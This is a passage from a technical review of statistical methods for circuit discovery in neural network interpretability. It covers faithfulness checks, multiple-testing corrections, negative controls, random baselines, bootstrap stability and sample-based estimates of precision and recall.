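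Geng and colleagues explain this by saying that ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, because its components receive replacements for the input that normally comes from the rest of the network. The replacements may disrupt one circuit less than another. To test this, they took 100 pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's activity on some of the connections outside each circuit and recalculated faithfulness. They grouped these connections by the node that receives them and, for each pair, tried up to 50 random selections of groups, from 80% of the groups down to 5%.

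In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single node. A circuit's faithfulness can therefore depend heavily on a few signals from outside it. Those signals might belong in the circuit, or they might only provide conditions that it needs to work. Geng and colleagues suggest that discovery methods should try to distinguish these two cases.

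The 96% figure is less decisive than it seems, since a search through 50 random changes could probably overturn many correct rankings too. It is also unclear how far altered conditions explain the misrankings in the table's first column, where both scores replace outside activity in the same way and the circuits therefore operate under similar conditions. Those two scores differ in their prompts and measure. As Geng and colleagues note, a tiny change in predictions can flip a close answer, while a large change elsewhere can leave the answer the same. Altered conditions are a more convincing explanation for replacements with averages or zeros, because the conditions then differ between the two scores.

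The study judges circuits by how often their answers agree with the model's, but a circuit with higher agreement doesn't necessarily have more true edges. The manual Docstring circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers, and two of the four methods produced circuits that average over 35%. The problem is clearer in the InterpBench networks, where the true circuit is built in and therefore known. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat the built-in circuit's average agreement on all ten of those networks. On one network, the built-in circuit agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers and EAP-IG's circuits of the same size agreed on 100%, so a circuit that differs from the built-in one can score higher.

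Researchers could answer the question more directly with the same networks by checking whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also contains more of the true edges. Each circuit would need only one score, because precision equals recall when a circuit is the same size as the reference.

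## Checking for false discoveries with controls, significance tests and repeated runs

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and parts of the brain appeared to respond. The standard analysis at the time tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks is prone to similar errors. Circuit discovery is likely to produce such errors because its methods examine tens of thousands of edges, few of which belong to the circuit.

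### Testing every edge

Suppose researchers measure the effect of ablating each edge on many prompts and select every edge whose effect differs from zero at the 5% level. By definition, 5% of the edges with no effect will pass. In the indirect-object task, 31,882 edges lie outside the circuit. If none of them has any effect, about 1,594 will pass by chance, more than the 1,041 edges in the circuit. A test with 80% power (the statistical term for recall) would find 833 true edges, so precision would be 34%. On Greater-Than, precision would be 11%.

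The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below about 1.5 in a million, which keeps the chance of even one false selection under 5%. Few users need that much protection, because a circuit with a handful of wrong edges is still useful. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of selected edges that are false:

1. Choose the share q to tolerate, say 5%.
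2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of q × i / m.
4. Find the last rank where the p-value is at or below its limit, and select that edge and every edge ranked above it.

For ten edges and q = 5%, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
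| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.050 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 4, so the procedure selects the first four edges, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value exceeds its limit. Six edges would pass with no correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni.

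The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false edges among those selected. At q = 5%, precision would average at least 95% over many repetitions of the experiment, counting an empty selection as perfect. Any single selection can have lower precision, and the procedure does not control recall.

Correction can severely reduce recall when true edges are rare. Suppose every true edge has an effect just large enough for 80% recall at the uncorrected 5% level. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, Benjamini–Hochberg would select about 234 true edges and 12 false ones, so precision would rise to 95% but recall would fall to 22%. Restoring 80% recall would take roughly twice as many prompts.

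### Dependent edges and tiny effects

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on a network's edges are not independent, because all the edges leaving one head carry the same output and researchers usually measure every edge on the same prompts. False edges may therefore pass in clumps, with almost none in one experiment and hundreds in the next.

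The Benjamini–Yekutieli version controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for GPT-2 Small's edges. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it on recordings of biological neurons, where 80 neurons give 6,320 possible directed connections and about 316 false discoveries at an uncorrected 5% level. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version selected fewer connections there than Benjamini–Hochberg. In the list of ten edges above, it would select only the first.

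A harder problem is that replacing almost any edge's activity in a trained network probably changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts almost every edge becomes significant. With about 78,000 prompts, an edge whose average effect is a hundredth of its standard deviation across prompts would pass an uncorrected 5% test four times in five. That number of prompts is realistic, since templates make them easy to generate and Wang and colleagues used 100,000. No correction for multiple tests solves this, because these edges do have an effect.

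Researchers can instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. They then have to justify the minimum, which largely determines how big the circuit is. ACDC's threshold τ is such a minimum, but it comes with no error rate. A component can also belong to the circuit without having a significant effect. For example, a backup head may have no effect until another head fails.

Most work on circuits has not adopted these methods. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, lists multiple-testing frameworks for circuit validation as something statisticians could contribute.

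### Networks with nothing to find

In a negative control, researchers run the method where there is nothing to discover. Conmy and colleagues did this with a two-layer model that performs induction, which means completing a repeated sequence such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They made a "reset" copy by shuffling parts of the query, key and value matrices in each layer. This destroyed the learned behaviour but left general properties of the activity, such as its average size, much the same. They then used each method to search the reset network for edges that would reproduce the original network's predictions.

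All the methods came much closer to the original predictions on the trained network than on the reset one, so all of them were using something the model had learned. But head importance scoring and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the reset network when ablation used zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress with corrupted activity too. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Subnetwork Probing probably does this because it trains its mask to match the target, and a network has so many possible subnetworks that some will match partly by luck.

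*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example with BERT, an older language model. When all of BERT's weights were random, many features of its activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these correlations, and a more serious problem is an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. The paper also suggests milder controls than randomising the whole network, such as resetting a single block or using a partly trained version of the model.

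A reset network could in principle provide an estimate of precision. If 1,000 edges score above some threshold in the trained network and 200 do in the reset one, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 are false. This rests on the doubtful assumption that false edges in the trained network score like edges in the reset network. The trained network has many other behaviours, and the edges that serve them may respond to the prompts in ways that no edge in a reset network does.

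Controls can also check that a method can detect a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits for copying rare and common words differ in their edges but not in what they do. Tests too weak to detect a difference in function could have given the same result, so the study included a control with six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation had already confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests correctly found different circuits.

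### Random circuits of the same size

Comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size tests whether any selection of that size would have worked. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random edges, so the random edges restored almost nothing.

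Seth and colleagues found smaller margins. In the five of 12 cases where they could calculate a ratio, their EAP-IG circuits scored 1.2 to 7.2 times as high as random subgraphs of the same size. In the other seven, the random subgraph scored zero or less. The lowest ratio came from the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B. Because the settings kept about 70% of the nodes, a random subgraph would contain about 70% of the circuit's nodes, so it isn't surprising that some did fairly well.

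Most random sets of edges don't connect the input to the output, so building the random circuits from complete paths makes the comparison fairer. The following table shows what each control can establish.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reset network | The method could produce the behaviour from almost any network | Which edges in the trained network are wrong |
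| Random edges, same number | Any set of that many edges would work | Whether the random sets failed only because they were disconnected |
| Random complete paths, same number of edges | Any connected circuit of that size would work | Whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges |

A circuit that beats all of 100 random circuits has a p-value of about 0.01. Because this is a single test of the whole circuit, the number of edges does not matter, but the test provides little information about individual edges. A selection with all 1,041 indirect-object edges and 1,000 wrong ones would easily beat random circuits of its size, although its precision is only 51%.

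### Tests of published circuits

The three tests that Shi and colleagues applied to published circuits check whether a circuit matches the full model, contains everything relevant to the task and has no redundant edges. Each test has its own null hypothesis:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other, within a chosen tolerance.
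- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing a given circuit edge has a larger effect than a chosen share of removals of redundant edges. Nobody knows in advance what removing a redundant edge looks like, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change.

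Of the three tests, the minimality test comes closest to testing precision, because it compares each selected edge with edges that are presumably false. But some of the random paths may carry useful signals, which would make the comparison too strict.

The compiled circuits passed every test, the induction circuit passed two, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. Shi and colleagues report no other passes in their summary of the results. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits barely affected how well they approximated the model, which suggests that a fair number of edges in published circuits are unnecessary.

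In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the evidence against it is weak. More circuits will therefore pass in a study with few prompts than in one with many. Correcting for multiple tests also makes a circuit more likely to pass, which is the opposite of its usual effect. Checking the minimality of the indirect-object circuit, for example, takes 1,041 tests, and a correction makes it harder to reject any one edge.

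The equivalence test also does not account for the size of differences. A circuit that does far better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass, while one that is very slightly worse on every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. In these tests the null hypothesis can be that the circuit is no better than a random one, so the circuit passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

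### Repeating the search

If a method selects quite different edges when the prompts change slightly, many of its selections probably depend on chance. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) tested this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using indirect-object identification, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. They changed the prompts in three ways, then measured the overlap between the resulting circuits (the Jaccard index) and how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

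| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: draw from the same prompts, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate a new set of prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of prompts. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between new samples. The two sets of prompts may have differed in some other way, such as their number or variety. The 15% in the last row is not quite comparable with the other figures, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

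The method's settings also affected which edges it found. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the method produced circuits whose overlap with a median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Six of the seven had an error of 19% or 20%, so the error rate could not be used to detect the differences in edges. These circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, and some indirect-object circuits had fewer than ten, so a few edges could change the overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting how much circuits vary under bootstrap resampling.

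Other studies found more stable circuits. Three runs in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, and Seth and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.92 over six models and two tasks. But two random selections that each keep 70% of the nodes have an expected overlap of 0.54, so 0.80 is less impressive for such large circuits than for small ones.

### Keeping only the stable edges

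In their 2025 competition entry, Nikankin and colleagues dropped edges whose effect changed sign between resamples of the prompts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges did so on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, and 6.5% did on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. To decide which edges to keep, they calculated an interval for each edge from τ bootstrap samples (this τ is unrelated to ACDC's threshold):

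mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / √τ

An edge was kept only if its whole interval was beyond a fixed threshold. This test is less strict than it looks, because the interval is too narrow. The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts. Dividing it by √τ, where τ is the number of bootstraps, gives only the uncertainty from having run few bootstraps. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as τ grows, however few prompts there are. With τ = 10, the interval is about a third as wide as a normal 95% interval. If the threshold were zero, roughly half of all edges with no effect would pass, instead of 5%.

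On its own, the filter still improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task in the validation data, so it helped to find edges that raise performance. But it worsened CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, in four of the six. In Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Many of the discarded edges were presumably weak but real, and the model's behaviour depended on their combined effect.

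*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal guarantee. Its procedure creates 1,000 reduced sets of prompts by deleting each prompt with probability p, then runs a discovery method of the user's choice on each set. It keeps edges that the method selects in more than a share τ of the runs, rejects edges that the method omits in more than that share, and abstains on the rest, which the final circuit also leaves out.

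The guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the original prompts. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r changed prompts, and the changes then make no difference. The changes can therefore alter an edge's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. If the rate started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this allows one changed prompt. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would allow 59 changed prompts, but would leave the method very little data to work from. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, whereas ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On Greater-Than, it needed 1% instead of 4%. Anani and colleagues tuned τ and p separately for each task and reported the best settings, so the reduction in edges may be smaller on a new task.

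### Stable errors

The proof by Anani and colleagues covers only a limited number of changed prompts, so it does not establish their claim that their circuits provably reflect the concept under study rather than quirks of the dataset. If every prompt follows the same template, an edge that responds to the template will appear in nearly every run, and the procedure will certify it.

Repetition removes errors that vary from run to run, but a biased method makes the same errors every time. EAP will miss an edge whose gradient is near zero on all the prompts, however often someone resamples them. ACDC visits edges in a fixed order, so when the circuit needs only one of two edges, it will tend to drop the same one in every run. A method that always returned the same 500 true edges and 500 false ones would have a perfect overlap of 1 between runs and a precision of 50%.

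Seth and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's circuits had a mean overlap of 0.80 across runs, but its 15 top-ranked nodes included only nine of the 15 heads they took from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Another method, CD-T, reproduced the behaviour well but found none of the 15. CD-T was not necessarily wrong, because twelve of its top nodes were MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Still, the results show that neither stability nor faithfulness can replace a check of the components themselves.

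Instability is more informative, at least when the circuits are the right size. Suppose two circuits each have as many edges as the true circuit and share a fraction f of their edges. If there is only one true circuit, their mean precision cannot exceed (1 + f)/2. For example, if they share 72% of their edges, their mean precision is at most 86%. The limit does not apply to circuits smaller than the true one, since two runs could each find a different 68 of the 262 Greater-Than edges and both have perfect precision.

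### Estimating precision from a random sample

Researchers can estimate precision without a complete reference circuit by drawing a random sample of the selected edges and checking each one thoroughly, for example by ablating it in several ways and in combination with other edges. If 70 of 100 sampled edges pass, the estimated precision is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. The number of edges to check depends on the desired margin of error and hardly at all on the size of the network.

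Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides formulas for a similar problem, estimating an average score from a limited number of experiments on a network. For any score between 0 and 1, a margin of ε at confidence 1 − δ needs at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence requires 185 checks. If the verdicts are yes-or-no, a more exact calculation is possible and about 100 are enough. Both figures assume that the researchers fix the number in advance. If they look at the results as they go and stop when they like them, the error rate rises. Asiaee's simplest correction for repeated looks would need about 890 checks for the same margin, though a more refined version reduced the number of checks by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

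Recall is much more expensive because it depends on the true edges that the method rejected. If a method selects k of N edges with precision P, and a share m of the rejected edges are true, then

recall = kP / [kP + (N − k)m]

The share m is tiny when true edges are rare. The table uses the imaginary method with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It assumes that the checks are always right and that researchers already know the precision.

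| | Indirect object | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected edges | 31,771 | 32,386 |
| True edges among them | 208 | 52 |
| Checks needed to find one true edge, on average | 153 | 623 |
| Checks needed to place recall between about 73% and 89% | 2,200 | 7,400 |
| Checks needed to place recall between about 77% and 83% | 10,000 | 21,000 |

Checking a small sample of rejected edges can miss the true ones among them. On the indirect-object task, 100 random checks would find no true edge about half the time. Finding none in n checks only shows, with 95% confidence, that less than about 3/n of the rejected edges are true. For n = 100, there could still be about 950 missed edges, which would mean a recall of 47%.

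Fewer checks may be needed if more of them are made just below the cut-off, where missed edges are most likely to be. Asiaee's method allows this without biasing the estimate, as long as every edge has some chance of selection and the calculation gives less weight to edges that were more likely to be drawn. However, the estimate can still be imprecise for edges further down the ranking. Suppose 90% of the missed indirect-object edges were among the next 3,000 in the ranking. Checking 500 of those would find about 31 true edges, enough for a rough estimate. Checking another 500 among the remaining 28,771 would probably find none, but there could still be up to about 170 missed edges among them.

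The check also needs to differ from the method it tests. If researchers verify ACDC's selections by ablating the same edges one at a time, nearly all the selected edges will pass, and the check will miss the same backup edges that ACDC missed. It would remove another source of bias to mix selected and rejected edges in one list, so that whoever checks them doesn't know which are which.

Even a very accurate check can badly distort an estimate of recall. A sample of 2,200 rejected indirect-object edges would contain about 14 true ones. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of false edges, it also accepts about 22 false ones, and the estimated recall falls from 80% to about 61%. Researchers can correct this with fairly little work, because they need to re-examine only the 36 or so edges that passed.
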